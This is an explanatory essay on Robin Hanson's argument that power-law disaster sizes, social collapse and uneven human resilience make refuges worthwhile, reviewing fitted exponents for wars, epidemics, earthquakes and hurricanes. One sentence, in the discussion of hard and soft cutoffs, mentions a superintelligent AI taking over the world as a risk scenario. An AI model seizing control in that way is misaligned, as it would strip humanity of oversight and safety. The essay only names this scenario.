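# Whether Catastrophes Escalate to Extinction: Disaster-Size Distributions and the Case for Refuges

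## The argument from disaster sizes to refuges

A refuge is a place meant to keep a group of people alive through a disaster that kills most of humanity, and to help them rebuild afterwards. Whether anyone should build one depends on whether very bad disasters tend to continue until nobody remains, and whether a few protected people could prevent that. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave a conditional answer to the first question and a tentative yes to the second. He extrapolated from the sizes of past wars, earthquakes and plagues to the rare events large enough to threaten everyone, and ended by imagining a refuge of secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine.

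### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious harm worldwide. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book where Hanson's argument was published, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) set no exact threshold, but they count 10 million deaths as enough and 10,000 as too few. By that standard, global catastrophes have happened many times, including the Black Death and the two world wars. Other definitions are stricter. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the research review *Extinction of the human species*, cites one that requires the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets only the looser definition.

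In a social collapse, a shock causes a disproportionately large fall in what a society can produce. The collapse can stay within one region. Hanson's examples include the Maya, who left their cities and declined sharply in number during a century of low rainfall that included three droughts, even though they had long experience with irrigation and dry years.

Extinction requires the death of every human being. A disaster could end electricity, cities and governments everywhere and still leave millions of people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh concluded that many of the threats researchers discuss could cause a global catastrophe but would be unlikely to wipe out the species on their own.

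Many writers nonetheless count extinction as a far greater loss than a disaster that kills 99% of people. With eight billion people alive, going from 99% to 100% adds about 80 million deaths, but it also prevents every later generation from existing. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) therefore valued preventing extinction at the value of all future human lives. Some critics, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, object that concern for possible future people draws attention away from catastrophes that people are living through now. Hanson allowed that humanity might have been about to end anyway, and that some other mammal might evolve a society worth respecting within a few million years. Since neither is certain, he still regarded extinction as a great harm beyond the deaths it causes.

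### From draft to book chapter

Hanson dated his draft August 2007 and thanked Matheny for comments on it. Matheny discussed refuges the same year in his own paper in *Risk Analysis*. He cited Hanson for the claim that a permanent refuge with as few as 100 occupants would significantly improve humanity's odds of survival. He also suggested that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space, and he knew of no existing refuge that was remote, self-sufficient and always occupied.

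In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Hanson gave a talk with the same title as his draft. Oxford University Press published Bostrom and Cirkovic's book that year, with Hanson's text almost unchanged as chapter 17. In September the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?* (Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković, 2008). One passage, which the blog post *Delaying The Inevitable* (The Dish, 2008) reprinted, links a species' chances of survival to its range and recommends settling space. A space colony, like a bunker, puts some people out of a disaster's reach.

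The idea has since had a mixed reception. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, took Hanson's and Matheny's papers as representative of the case for refuges and doubted that refuges would help much in many catastrophes. Hanson himself called his analysis "very crude and initial" and thought that a more careful and numerically precise one might well be worth the effort. His description is fair, since he borrowed his exponents from other researchers and discussed social collapse almost entirely in words, representing its effect on deaths with one speculative line on a graph.

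### How a power law works

Some quantities cluster around a typical value. Adult heights do, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. Deaths in wars do not: most wars kill comparatively few people and a handful kill millions. A power law is a simple rule for quantities as uneven as that. Multiply the size by a given factor, and the chance of exceeding it always shrinks in the same proportion, wherever one starts. In symbols,

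$$P(S > s) = k\,s^{-\alpha}$$

where $S$ is the severity of a disaster, $s$ is any size one cares to name, $k$ is a constant that sets how common such disasters are, and $\alpha$ is the exponent. The left-hand side is the chance, within some short span of time, of a disaster worse than $s$.

A hypothetical kind of disaster with an exponent of 0.5 might kill at least 100 people on 1,000 occasions over some long period. Each hundredfold increase in the death toll divides the number of disasters at least that large by 10, the square root of 100. So 100 of the 1,000 disasters would kill at least 10,000 people, ten at least a million, and one at least 100 million.

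Subtraction then gives 900 disasters with between 100 and 10,000 deaths, 90 with between 10,000 and a million, and nine with between a million and 100 million. The average death tolls in these bands are 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million. Each band has a tenth as many disasters as the one below it, but they are a hundred times deadlier on average, so the total number of deaths is ten times higher.

The table compares this disaster with two others that also kill at least 100 people on 1,000 occasions but have higher exponents. Each entry is the expected total number of deaths in that band.

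| Deaths per disaster | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 900,000 | 460,000 | 198,000 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 9 million | 460,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 million to 100 million | 90 million | 460,000 | 20 |

When the exponent is 1, small and large events contribute equally to the total. Hanson illustrated this with earthquake energy, which roughly follows such a law. Earthquakes between half a given energy and that energy are twice as common as those between that energy and twice as much, but each releases half as much energy on average, so the two groups release the same total. When the exponent is above 1, small events do most of the harm, as with car accidents, and a society can more or less ignore the possibility of an enormous one. When it is below 1, the largest events do most of the harm.

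At an exponent of 1 or less, the total number of deaths also grows without limit, because each larger band adds at least as many deaths as the one before. The formula must therefore fail somewhere, since no disaster can kill more people than exist. Past disasters offer little guidance on how it fails. As Hanson pointed out, the data contain no event that killed most of humanity, so anyone who extends the curve that far is guessing at its shape.

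### The argument in six claims

Hanson did not number his steps, but the argument has six, and each of them could be wrong.

1. The sizes of many kinds of disaster follow a power law, and continue to follow it up to events far larger than any on record.
2. For some kinds, including wars and plagues, the exponent is below 1, so the rare largest events carry most of the expected deaths.
3. Social collapse multiplies the deaths that a large disaster causes directly.
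4. People differ greatly in their resistance to disaster, so that as disasters get worse the number of survivors dwindles and does not drop straight to zero.
5. A disaster may therefore leave a number of survivors close to the survival threshold, the smallest number from which humanity could recover.
6. In that case a small refuge could decide whether humanity recovers.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that if governments pay to prevent small wars and outbreaks, and the largest ones account for more of the expected deaths, governments should spend more on preventing the largest. Hanson treated the power law as a reference case, because researchers know the exponents only for the range of sizes in their data and some prefer other curves. A kind of disaster deserves less concern if its largest events turn out to be rarer than the power law predicts, and more if they turn out to be more common. He added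 that big wars and plagues often begin as small ones that go wrong, so stopping the small ones may be the best protection. But preventing small disasters can conflict with preventing large ones. On his account, nuclear weapons can discourage small wars and encourage large ones.

Hanson reasoned that if only the number of deaths matters, the most important disasters are those that kill about half of humanity, because worse ones are rarer and can kill at most about twice as many people.

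Claim 3 rests on an account of what makes societies productive. Besides land, tools and skills, a society has what Hanson called social capital, the ways people have found to coordinate, from households and firms to law and government. Output depends on a balance among these, and on specialists who supply power, water, food, transport and medicine to everyone else. If one of those systems fails for long enough, the others can fail too. Fear does further damage. People mostly refrain from cheating one another because others may find out and avoid them later, and that restraint weakens when the future is in doubt. In Hanson's example, a judge whose life is in danger takes a bribe, thieves come to expect that they will escape punishment, and owners stop investing in anything a thief could carry off. Banks and paper money can stop working because nobody trusts them. Because the public knows that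 leaders have a motive to understate the trouble, people give less weight even to accurate announcements. Hanson compared this process to a fall on a staircase, in which most of the danger comes after the first slip.

The evidence for this multiplier is limited. Hanson observed that deaths from some disasters rise faster than physical force, so a strong earthquake kills more people per unit of energy than a weak one. He granted that social collapse may not be the reason. Buildings that withstand a moderate tremor but fall in a strong one would produce the same pattern. The causes of the ancient collapses he cited are also disputed. Some scholars think the societies outgrew their environment or became top-heavy, while others blame changes in climate.

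Much of the case for refuges depends on claim 4. The hard cutoff assumes that everyone resists a disaster about equally well, so a disaster slightly stronger than the worst survivable one kills everybody, and almost no disaster leaves just a few people alive. The soft cutoff assumes that people differ greatly, because some live far from the rest or have stores of food, better health or stronger defences. In Hanson's version of the soft cutoff, doubling the strength of an already enormous disaster only halves the number of survivors. In his worked illustration, the yearly chance of extinction is several hundred times higher under the hard cutoff. This complicates the case for building a refuge, because a refuge would help under the soft cutoff, where extinction is less likely.

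Hanson concluded that where people vary little in resistance, there is hardly any point in preparing for extinction, and the only hope is to prevent large disasters. But people may resist some disaster about equally only because nobody has yet built anything to withstand it, and a strong enough refuge would create the missing variation. Hanson came close to this point when he described refuges as a way to increase the variation in resistance. His conclusion does hold for a disaster against which walls, distance and stored food are all useless. Bostrom and Cirkovic set aside particle accelerator accidents and a superintelligent AI taking over the world on similar grounds, since humanity would probably be either safe or finished, with little in between.

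Claims 5 and 6 involve the survival threshold, which Hanson assumed to be 100 people living near one another because groups of about seventy seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and of the Americas. If a plague and the collapse after it left 80 people alive, all in one valley, then on Hanson's assumption their line would die out within a few generations, and 30 more people from a refuge within walking distance would save the species. Those 30 would make no meaningful difference if eight million people survived, and they could not help if the disaster also destroyed the refuge. A refuge of that size is therefore decisive only when the number of survivors outside it falls within a narrow range, whereas one with 100 or more occupants might sustain the species alone.

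The survivors' location matters as well as their number. Hanson thought that humanity might need many thousands of survivors if they were scattered across the Earth with no way to reach one another. People in a refuge would at least start out in the same place.

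## Fitting a distribution to disaster sizes

Hanson's argument depends on the quality of the fits behind his borrowed exponents. To get an exponent such as 0.41 from a list of past disasters, a researcher chooses a measure of size, a record of events, and a size above which the power law should hold. The researcher then estimates the exponent and checks whether some other curve fits equally well. Each of these choices can change the result, sometimes moving the exponent from one side of 1 to the other.

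### What to measure and what to count

The size of an earthquake can mean the energy it releases, the money it costs or the number of people it kills. Hanson listed an exponent of 1 for earthquake energy and 0.41 for earthquake deaths. For hurricanes he gave about 1 for energy, 0.98 for dollar losses and 0.58 for deaths. Social collapse is one possible reason deaths have the lowest exponents. Another is that deaths also depend on where a disaster strikes. People live very unevenly over the Earth, so the occasional strong earthquake under a crowded city could produce the lower exponent even if no society ever collapsed.

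A disaster's size can be measured as a number of deaths or as a share of the world's population. The Antonine plague of 165 to 180 killed about 7.5 million people, which *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) puts at 3.7% of humanity, equivalent to 283 million people today. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) preferred raw counts. He argued that dividing war deaths by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled.

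The choice of data matters as much. Clauset left out civil wars because they have different causes and tend to be smaller than wars between states, although they are about three times as numerous. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), the median interstate war since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, compared with 684 for the median civil war since 1946.

The fitted exponent can also depend on whether researchers count whole wars or the attacks within them. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019) noted in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* that researchers find exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 for whole wars, but typically about 1.5 for the separate attacks and battles within one war. They showed by simulation that the two findings are compatible. They drew the sizes of individual attacks from power laws with exponents scattered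 around 1.5, added the attacks up into 1,000 artificial wars, and recovered exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 for the totals. A few of the artificial wars happened to have both very many attacks and an unusual share of large ones, and these made the tail of the distribution heavier.

### The threshold and the exponent

Hardly any record follows a power law all the way down to its smallest events, so researchers discard everything below some threshold and fit the rest. The usual recipe comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, a paper that Hanson cited. If $n$ events have sizes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at or above a threshold $m$, the maximum-likelihood estimate (the exponent that would make the observed sizes most probable) is

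$$\hat\alpha = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln (x_i/m)}$$

with a standard error of roughly $\hat\alpha/\sqrt{n}$.

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 deaths and the record holds four disasters, which killed 2,000, 5,000, 20,000 and a million people. The natural logarithms of the death tolls divided by the threshold are 0.69, 1.61, 3.00 and 6.91, which add up to 12.21. Dividing the number of disasters, 4, by this sum gives an exponent of 0.33. Without the largest disaster the exponent would be 0.57, so one event can change the estimate a lot when the record is short.

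Many researchers have instead drawn a histogram on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line to it. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 artificial numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 1.5. Maximum likelihood estimated the exponent at 1.50. The straight line gave 0.39 or 0.19, depending on the width of the bars, and its error estimates did not reveal the problem. A mistake this large would lead a researcher to conclude that giant events do most of the harm when small ones do.

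Setting the threshold is harder. If it is too low, events that do not follow the power law distort the estimate, and if it is too high, too few events remain. Clauset and colleagues pick the threshold that minimizes the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. In their tests this worked well with about 1,000 events above the threshold, and they suggested a minimum of 50 for estimating the exponent. Records of wars and great epidemics barely reach 50 and never come near 1,000. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) criticizes the method as ad hoc and reports that it rejected a power law for artificial data that did follow one.

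### Rival curves

The formula returns an exponent for any list of numbers, whether or not a power law describes them. Clauset and colleagues therefore generate many artificial records from the fitted curve and measure how far each one strays from it. The p-value is the share that stray at least as far as the real record does, and they consider a power law plausible if that share is at least 0.1. The p-value is sensitive to how the data were compiled. In one database's data on Angola's civil war, 36% of the "events" lumped several incidents together, and when Spagat and colleagues removed them, the p-value rose from 0.14 to 0.81.

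A power law can pass this test even if another distribution describes the data better. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Over a limited range, a broad lognormal looks almost the same as a power law, but its apparent exponent rises with event size, so it gives fewer giant events and a finite average.

Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets, from city populations to solar flares, and found 17 consistent with a power law. The power law convincingly beat every alternative in only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The lognormal was just as plausible for wars and terrorist attacks. Clauset and colleagues added that curves indistinguishable within the range of the data can give enormously different estimates for rare, much larger events, and Hanson's argument relies on such an estimate.

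### Hanson's exponents and the dividing line at 1

Under the power law $P(S > s) = k\,s^{-\alpha}$, doubling the size divides the number of disasters by $2^{\alpha}$ and doubles the average harm per disaster. Disasters of size $2s$ to $4s$ therefore cause $2^{1-\alpha}$ times as much expected harm as those of size $s$ to $2s$. This ratio equals 1 only when $\alpha = 1$. The table lists the ratio for each exponent Hanson used.

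| Disaster | Measure of size | Exponent | Harm in each doubling of size, relative to the one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles and whooping cough | Deaths | 0.26 | 1.67 |
| Wars | Deaths | 0.41 | 1.51 |
| Earthquakes | Deaths or money | 0.41 | 1.51 |
| Hurricanes | Deaths | 0.58 | 1.34 |
| Forest fires | Area | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| Hurricanes | Money | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Earthquakes | Energy | 1 | 1 |
| Floods | Deaths | 1.35 | 0.78 |
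| Tornadoes | Deaths | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| Windstorms | Energy | 12 | 0.0005 |

These ratios compound. Over ten doublings, which multiply a disaster's size by about a thousand, expected deaths per band rise about sixtyfold for wars and fall to a sixteenth for terrorist attacks. Hanson therefore worried only somewhat about floods, tornadoes and terrorism, and set windstorms aside.

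### Density exponents and cumulative exponents

Some published exponents differ from those in the table because they are density exponents. A density exponent describes how quickly the chance of an event of *about* a given size falls as size increases, whereas Hanson's exponents describe the chance of *exceeding* that size. The density is the slope of the cumulative curve, and the slope of $s^{-\alpha}$ is proportional to $s^{-(\alpha+1)}$, so the density exponent is always larger by 1. Clauset's exponent for interstate wars, 1.53, is a density exponent and equals 0.53 in Hanson's terms. Mistaking it for one of Hanson's exponents would group wars with floods and tornadoes. The published figure for terrorist attacks, about 2.4, likewise becomes the 1.4 in the table.

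Specialists in extreme events often report a third number, the tail parameter, which is the reciprocal of the cumulative exponent. Cirillo and Taleb's tail parameter for epidemics is 1.62, so their cumulative exponent is 0.62. Subtracting 1 from 1.62 happens to give the same answer, but this conversion is generally wrong. For example, a tail parameter of 1.40 corresponds to an exponent of 0.71, while subtracting 1 would give 0.40.

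*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) fits power laws to several databases by maximum likelihood and reports the density exponents, shown below beside Hanson's figures for deaths.

| Record | Fitted above | Density exponent | Cumulative exponent | Hanson's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars of all kinds, 1816–2007 | 3,000 deaths | 1.63 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
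| Armed conflicts, 1946–2008 | 1,000 deaths | 1.54 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Earthquakes, 1900–2013 | 1,000 deaths | 1.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Storms, 1900–2013 | 100 deaths | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 (hurricanes) |
| Wildfires, 1900–2013 | 50 deaths | 1.51 | 0.51 | none |

All the newer exponents are higher than Hanson's, so the largest events account for somewhat less of the expected harm than he supposed. The exponents are still well below 1, and on this evidence his division between the two groups holds for wars, earthquakes and storms. I would not rely on the wildfire row, though, because its 146 fires killed 3,665 people in total and provide no evidence of how a global catastrophe would behave.

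Published exponents for wildfire size, measured by area burned, also differ widely. The exponents that Chatterjee and Chakrabarti collected from earlier work come to between 0.3 and 0.5, and Hanson used 0.66. Clauset and colleagues got 1.2 for fires on US federal land, and found that a power law with a cutoff at large sizes fitted much better than a pure one.

### Extending the record of wars

Clauset's record contains 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The largest is the Second World War, with 16,634,907. He fitted a power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and found an exponent of 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. A new war began on average every 1.91 years. Combining this rate with the distribution of war sizes, Clauset estimated a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World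 War, and an average of one such war every 161 years.

A rough version of the calculation starts with 51 wars above the threshold in 181 years, or 0.28 a year. The share of these that should reach the size of the Second World War is $(16{,}634{,}907/7{,}061)^{-0.53}$, or 1.6%, which gives one such war about every 220 years. Clauset's interval is shorter, probably because he averaged over many curves, each fitted to a random resampling of the record, and the curves with fatter tails raise the average frequency.

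He also assumed that wars keep arriving at the same rate and with the same spread of sizes, although many scholars believe that the world became more peaceful after 1945. Clauset found that most simulated histories with constant rates contain a lull at least as long as the recent one, which would have to last about another century before it counted as statistical evidence of change. His result does not rule out a modest improvement.

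About 8.2 billion people are alive, 493 times the number of battle deaths in the Second World War. If the curve continues to that size, a war that killed everyone should be about 27 times rarer than one the size of the Second World War, since 493 raised to the power 0.53 is about 27. That is one in roughly 4,300 years, or a 2.3% chance per century.

That is how often the fitted curve predicts a war with at least as many battle deaths as there are people alive today, if the curve still holds at nearly 500 times the size of the largest war on record. It is a poor estimate of the chance that a war will kill everyone, because Clauset counted only battle deaths and armies have always been a fraction of humanity. Counting civilians would shorten the interval, since a war could then reach the same total with fewer battle deaths. An upper limit on the size of wars would lengthen it, possibly to infinity.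 Whether a war of that nominal size would leave survivors depends on the choice between the hard and the soft cutoff.

Changing only the exponent changes the estimate considerably. Starting from the same 161 years, Hanson's exponent of 0.41 gives one such war in about 2,000 years, and Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's 0.63 gives one in about 8,000. A lognormal tail would make such a war rarer still.

Clauset has published an extrapolation that reaches less far, to a war with a billion battle deaths. According to *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* in Nautilus, his median forecast was a wait of 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of a wait under 400 years and a 95% chance of one under 11,000. Scaling up from 161 years in the naive way gives about 1,400, which roughly agrees with his median. But the upper end of his range is more than 25 times the lower end, even for a war that would kill only an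 eighth of humanity.

### Epidemics

Hanson had little evidence on plagues. He applied a single exponent, 0.26, estimated from measles and whooping cough, to plagues in general. Later researchers compiled records of major epidemics of every kind and found exponents from about 0.3 to above 1.

Cirillo and Taleb listed 72 epidemics that killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They transformed the death tolls to account for the limit set by the world's population, then fitted a distribution to the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and obtained their exponent of 0.62. One standard error either way takes the exponent from about 0.47 to 0.91.

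In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) fitted a power law to the same 72 epidemics and found that the exponent rose with the threshold. It was 0.34 for the 43 epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths, 0.45 for the 21 with more than about 360,000, and above 1 at the highest thresholds. If the data followed a power law, the exponent would stay roughly the same at every threshold. Lognormal data produce a rising exponent, and Corral found the same rise when he generated artificial lognormal data. The power law and the lognormal fitted the 21 largest epidemics about equally well, but the lognormal fitted significantly better once he included smaller ones.

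The choice of distribution makes a large difference to the expected death toll. In 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral calculated, as a mathematical exercise, the expected final toll of an epidemic that had already killed that many. The 18 past epidemics that had reached a million deaths averaged 21 million. His fitted lognormal gave an average of 109 million, and a power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average.

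Corral also doubted that the list was complete. Between 735 and 1485 it contains a single epidemic, the Black Death, and since 2000 it contains about one every two years. He found ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths each that were missing from it. Records of this sort tend to include the largest epidemics and omit smaller ones, which makes the exponent come out too low and the tail look too fat. When he restricted the list to the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, which are more evenly spread and exclude the Black Death, the exponent only fell from 0.34 to 0.33. He took this to mean that the shorter list was about as incomplete as the longer one.

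Corral gave a theoretical reason to expect a power law anyway. If each infected person infects on average fewer than one other, an outbreak dies out while it is small. If the average is well above one, the outbreak can grow until something stops it. When the average is exactly one, the final sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. People respond to a large epidemic by avoiding contact, which pushes the average down towards one, so large epidemics might end up near that value. Corral considered this model highly idealized and thought it did not strengthen the historical evidence.

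In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) built a longer record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of world population, and found an exponent of 0.71. This exponent is not directly comparable with the others, because an epidemic that kills 1% of humanity in six months is eight times as intense as one that kills the same share over four years.

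They left out ongoing epidemics, such as AIDS and COVID-19, and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, which in practice excluded everything after 1945. The fitted curve therefore describes epidemics that ended without modern medicine. The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, and that affects the forecast as much as the exponent does. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza had a recurrence time of 91 years when it struck and has one of 400 years now. If new diseases emerged three times as often, as they might in the coming decades, the recurrence time would fall to 127 years.

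Extrapolating this curve as far as the war curve gives a frequency of a similar order of magnitude. An epidemic that killed half of humanity within a year would be about 88 times as intense as the 1918 influenza. With an exponent of 0.71, it would be about 24 times rarer, occurring once in a little under 10,000 years. In a conference abstract the same year, Marani and colleagues estimated that the interval for a pandemic that kills most of the world's population is less than 12,000 years. They assumed that a vaccine or treatment would take a year to develop and begin distributing, an assumption they called optimistic.

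## Checking whether the largest predicted disasters can happen

The estimates of one extinction-sized war in about 4,300 years, and one epidemic that kills half of humanity in a little under 10,000 years, hold only if the fitted curves continue far beyond the recorded events. Other evidence can support or weaken that assumption. Physics may rule out an event of the predicted size, or there may be no process by which a small event could grow that large. If a curve implies that humanity should have died out long ago, the curve is wrong somewhere. These checks remove earthquakes, and very probably hurricanes, from Hanson's list of threats to the species, but they cast much less doubt on the estimate for wars.

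### Physical limits on earthquakes and hurricanes

Hanson listed earthquakes and wars among the disasters that could kill most people on Earth. Beckstead objected that no earthquake could do that. Rock breaks under enough pressure, which seems to limit earthquakes to not much more than magnitude 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Beckstead thought physical limits probably apply to hurricanes too. Hanson treated the power law only as a reference case, which allows for such limits, so the objection weakens his choice of examples more than his method.

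The US Geological Survey arrives at a similar limit for a different reason. Its page *Can megaquakes really happen* explains that an earthquake's magnitude depends on the length of the fault. The Chilean earthquake, which the agency puts at magnitude 9.5, occurred on a fault almost 1,000 miles long. A fault long enough for magnitude 10 would extend around most of the planet, and geologists know of none.

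Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, started from the measured speed of the Earth's plates. Over the long run, earthquakes have to release most of the strain that plate movement builds up. Kagan and Jackson measured an earthquake's size by its seismic moment, which combines the area of fault that slips, the distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. Each one-unit increase in magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32. The exponent for seismic moment is roughly 0.6 to 0.67. (Hanson's figure of 1 for earthquake energy is probably the slope against magnitude, which is 1.5 times steeper.) With an exponent below 1, earthquakes that followed a power law without an upper limit would release an infinite amount of moment, but the plates supply only a finite amount. The curve must therefore bend down at a size determined by that supply.

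Kagan and Jackson put the bend, above which earthquakes become much rarer than the power law predicts, between magnitude 9.0 and 9.7 for all the major subduction zones, where one plate slides under another. The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. With an exponent of two-thirds, doubling the assumed supply of seismic moment multiplies the moment at the bend by eight, which adds 0.6 to the magnitude. Kagan and Jackson avoided the phrase "maximum magnitude" because they knew of no evidence that a larger earthquake is impossible.

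Limits inferred from past events can be far too low. Japan's official hazard map gave about 7.7 as the largest magnitude to expect off the Tohoku coast. The March 2011 earthquake there was magnitude 9.1, with more than a hundred times the seismic moment, and it killed nearly 20,000 people. Even a simple statistical test on the earthquakes recorded before 2011 would have put the bend in the size distribution no lower than about 8.2. The absence of a giant earthquake or war from the record is weak evidence that one cannot happen.

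A limit on earthquake magnitude does not directly limit deaths, but one rupture and its tsunami can reach only the people around one stretch of coast or fault. For an earthquake to cause extinction, social collapse would have to kill everyone else. The Tohoku earthquake did more than $300 billion of damage to one of the world's most industrialized countries without causing social collapse.

Hurricanes draw their energy from warm water and weaken over land or cold sea. In *Scaling of Tropical-Cyclone Dissipation*, Ossó, Corral and Llebot (2009) estimated the energy released by each of about 2,400 storms by summing the cube of its maximum wind speed over its life. In all four ocean basins they studied, the sizes followed a power law with a cumulative exponent between about 0 and 0.2, lower even than Hanson's exponent for wars. The frequency dropped quickly at the largest sizes, however, which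 they attributed to storms running out of ocean. *Tropical Cyclones as a Critical Phenomenon*, a later paper on the same measure, estimates that land or cold water very probably interferes with storms that reach about $10^{11}$ cubic metres per second squared. A storm with steady winds of 70 metres a second, the threshold of category 5, would reach that size in less than three and a half days.

This limit can move, since the fall-off began at larger sizes in years when the North Atlantic and the northeastern Pacific were warmer than usual. Wehner and Kossin (2024), in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, used a theory that treats a hurricane as a heat engine running between the warm sea surface and the cold air above the storm, with conditions at both ends setting a ceiling on its wind speed. They calculated that the chance of this ceiling exceeding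 86 metres a second has more than doubled since 1979. Five storms have passed that speed, all between 2013 and 2021. Wind speed is also a poor guide to deaths, since wind directly caused only 8% of hurricane deaths in the United States, while coastal surges caused 49%. Still, a hurricane does not endanger people on another continent, so Beckstead's "likely" seems about right.

### When the population is the only limit

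Plate movement limits the size of earthquakes, but the only certain limit on deaths from a war or epidemic is the number of people alive. A power law has no such limit, and if its exponent is below 1, its average is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found a way to incorporate the population limit.

Cirillo and Taleb's record covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each. Unlike Clauset's, it includes civilian deaths and deaths under Stalin and Mao. They scaled each death toll to a world population of 7.2 billion. For example, their middle estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million deaths, when about 240 million people were alive. This becomes roughly 390 million after scaling. For conflicts with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths, they found an exponent of 0.63.

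They then transformed the death tolls. If $Y$ is the number of deaths, $L$ the smallest number they count and $H$ the world population, the transformed size is

$$Z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

When $L$ is 145,000 and $H$ is 7.2 billion, the formula hardly changes any death toll seen so far, but it maps tolls approaching extinction to values that increase without limit.

| Deaths | Share of humanity | Transformed size |
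|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.14% | 10.01 million |
| 3.6 billion | 50% | 5.0 billion |
| 7.128 billion | 99% | 33 billion |
| 7.2 billion | 100% | Infinite |

$Z$ has no upper limit, so a heavy-tailed curve with no upper limit can properly describe it. Cirillo and Taleb fitted such a curve to $Z$, converted the result back into deaths and calculated the average. They called this the shadow mean because it includes very large conflicts that could happen but are missing from the record. For conflicts above the threshold, it was 36.9 million rescaled deaths, compared with an average of 17.7 million for the conflicts in the record. On this estimate, averaging past conflicts underestimates the expected harm by about half. With a ceiling of 9 billion people, the shadow mean rose only to 40.4 million.

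Cirillo and Taleb also tested whether poor historical data could have produced the heavy tail. They resampled their data 100,000 times, and the exponent reached 1 or more in fewer than 0.5% of the samples. Randomly removing up to a tenth of the conflicts also rarely changed the result, unless most of those removed were very large, such as the world wars.

The method's estimates of averages are more convincing than its estimates of extinction risk. The curve's shape near the ceiling depends on the logarithm in the formula, which Cirillo and Taleb chose for convenience. With their exponent, a conflict that left fewer than 100 people alive would be about a sixth as likely as one that killed 63% of humanity. No past war provides evidence for it, and another transformation with the same ceiling could give a very different ratio.

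The largest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's rescaled data, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of the world's population. Extinction would be about five times as large, compared with 493 times the battle deaths of the Second World War. But the 19% depends on uncertain ancient figures and treats several decades of fighting as a single event. Cirillo and Taleb warned that the toll of the An Lushan rebellion could be ten times too high, since a drop in the tax census may partly reflect a shortage of tax collectors.

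Clauset rejects the rescaling, while *Is the Risk of War Declining?*, Sense About Science USA's commentary on Cirillo and Taleb's paper, considers it appropriate. Cirillo and Taleb concluded, as Clauset later did, that the decades without a world war don't prove the age is more peaceful, because conflicts with at least 5 million deaths, before any rescaling, came 93 years apart on average. In a forum thread that shares the paper's title, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, one commenter complained that this reasoning treats both a long war and a long peace as proof of danger. The commenter fairly warns against using the statistics as an answer to everything, but overlooks the paper's position that the data counted neither for nor against a lasting change.

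### How a small war becomes a large one

A single curve covering both small and enormous wars is more plausible if small wars can grow. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset and three political scientists, Barbara Walter, Lars-Erik Cederman and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. Their data covered 299 civil wars and 22 wars that were either between states or fought outside a state's own territory. A war can become large because it starts with heavy fighting, lasts a long time, or intensifies.

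A war's length explained little about how many people it killed. The Ethiopian government and the Oromo Liberation Front had been fighting for 25 years by 2008, with an estimated 650 deaths, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in the four years from 1946. To measure how much a war intensified, the four researchers divided each year's deaths by the previous year's and called the result the escalation factor. If a war kills 2,000 people one year and 10,000 the next, the factor is 5. If it kills 30,000 and then 5,000, the factor is one-sixth.

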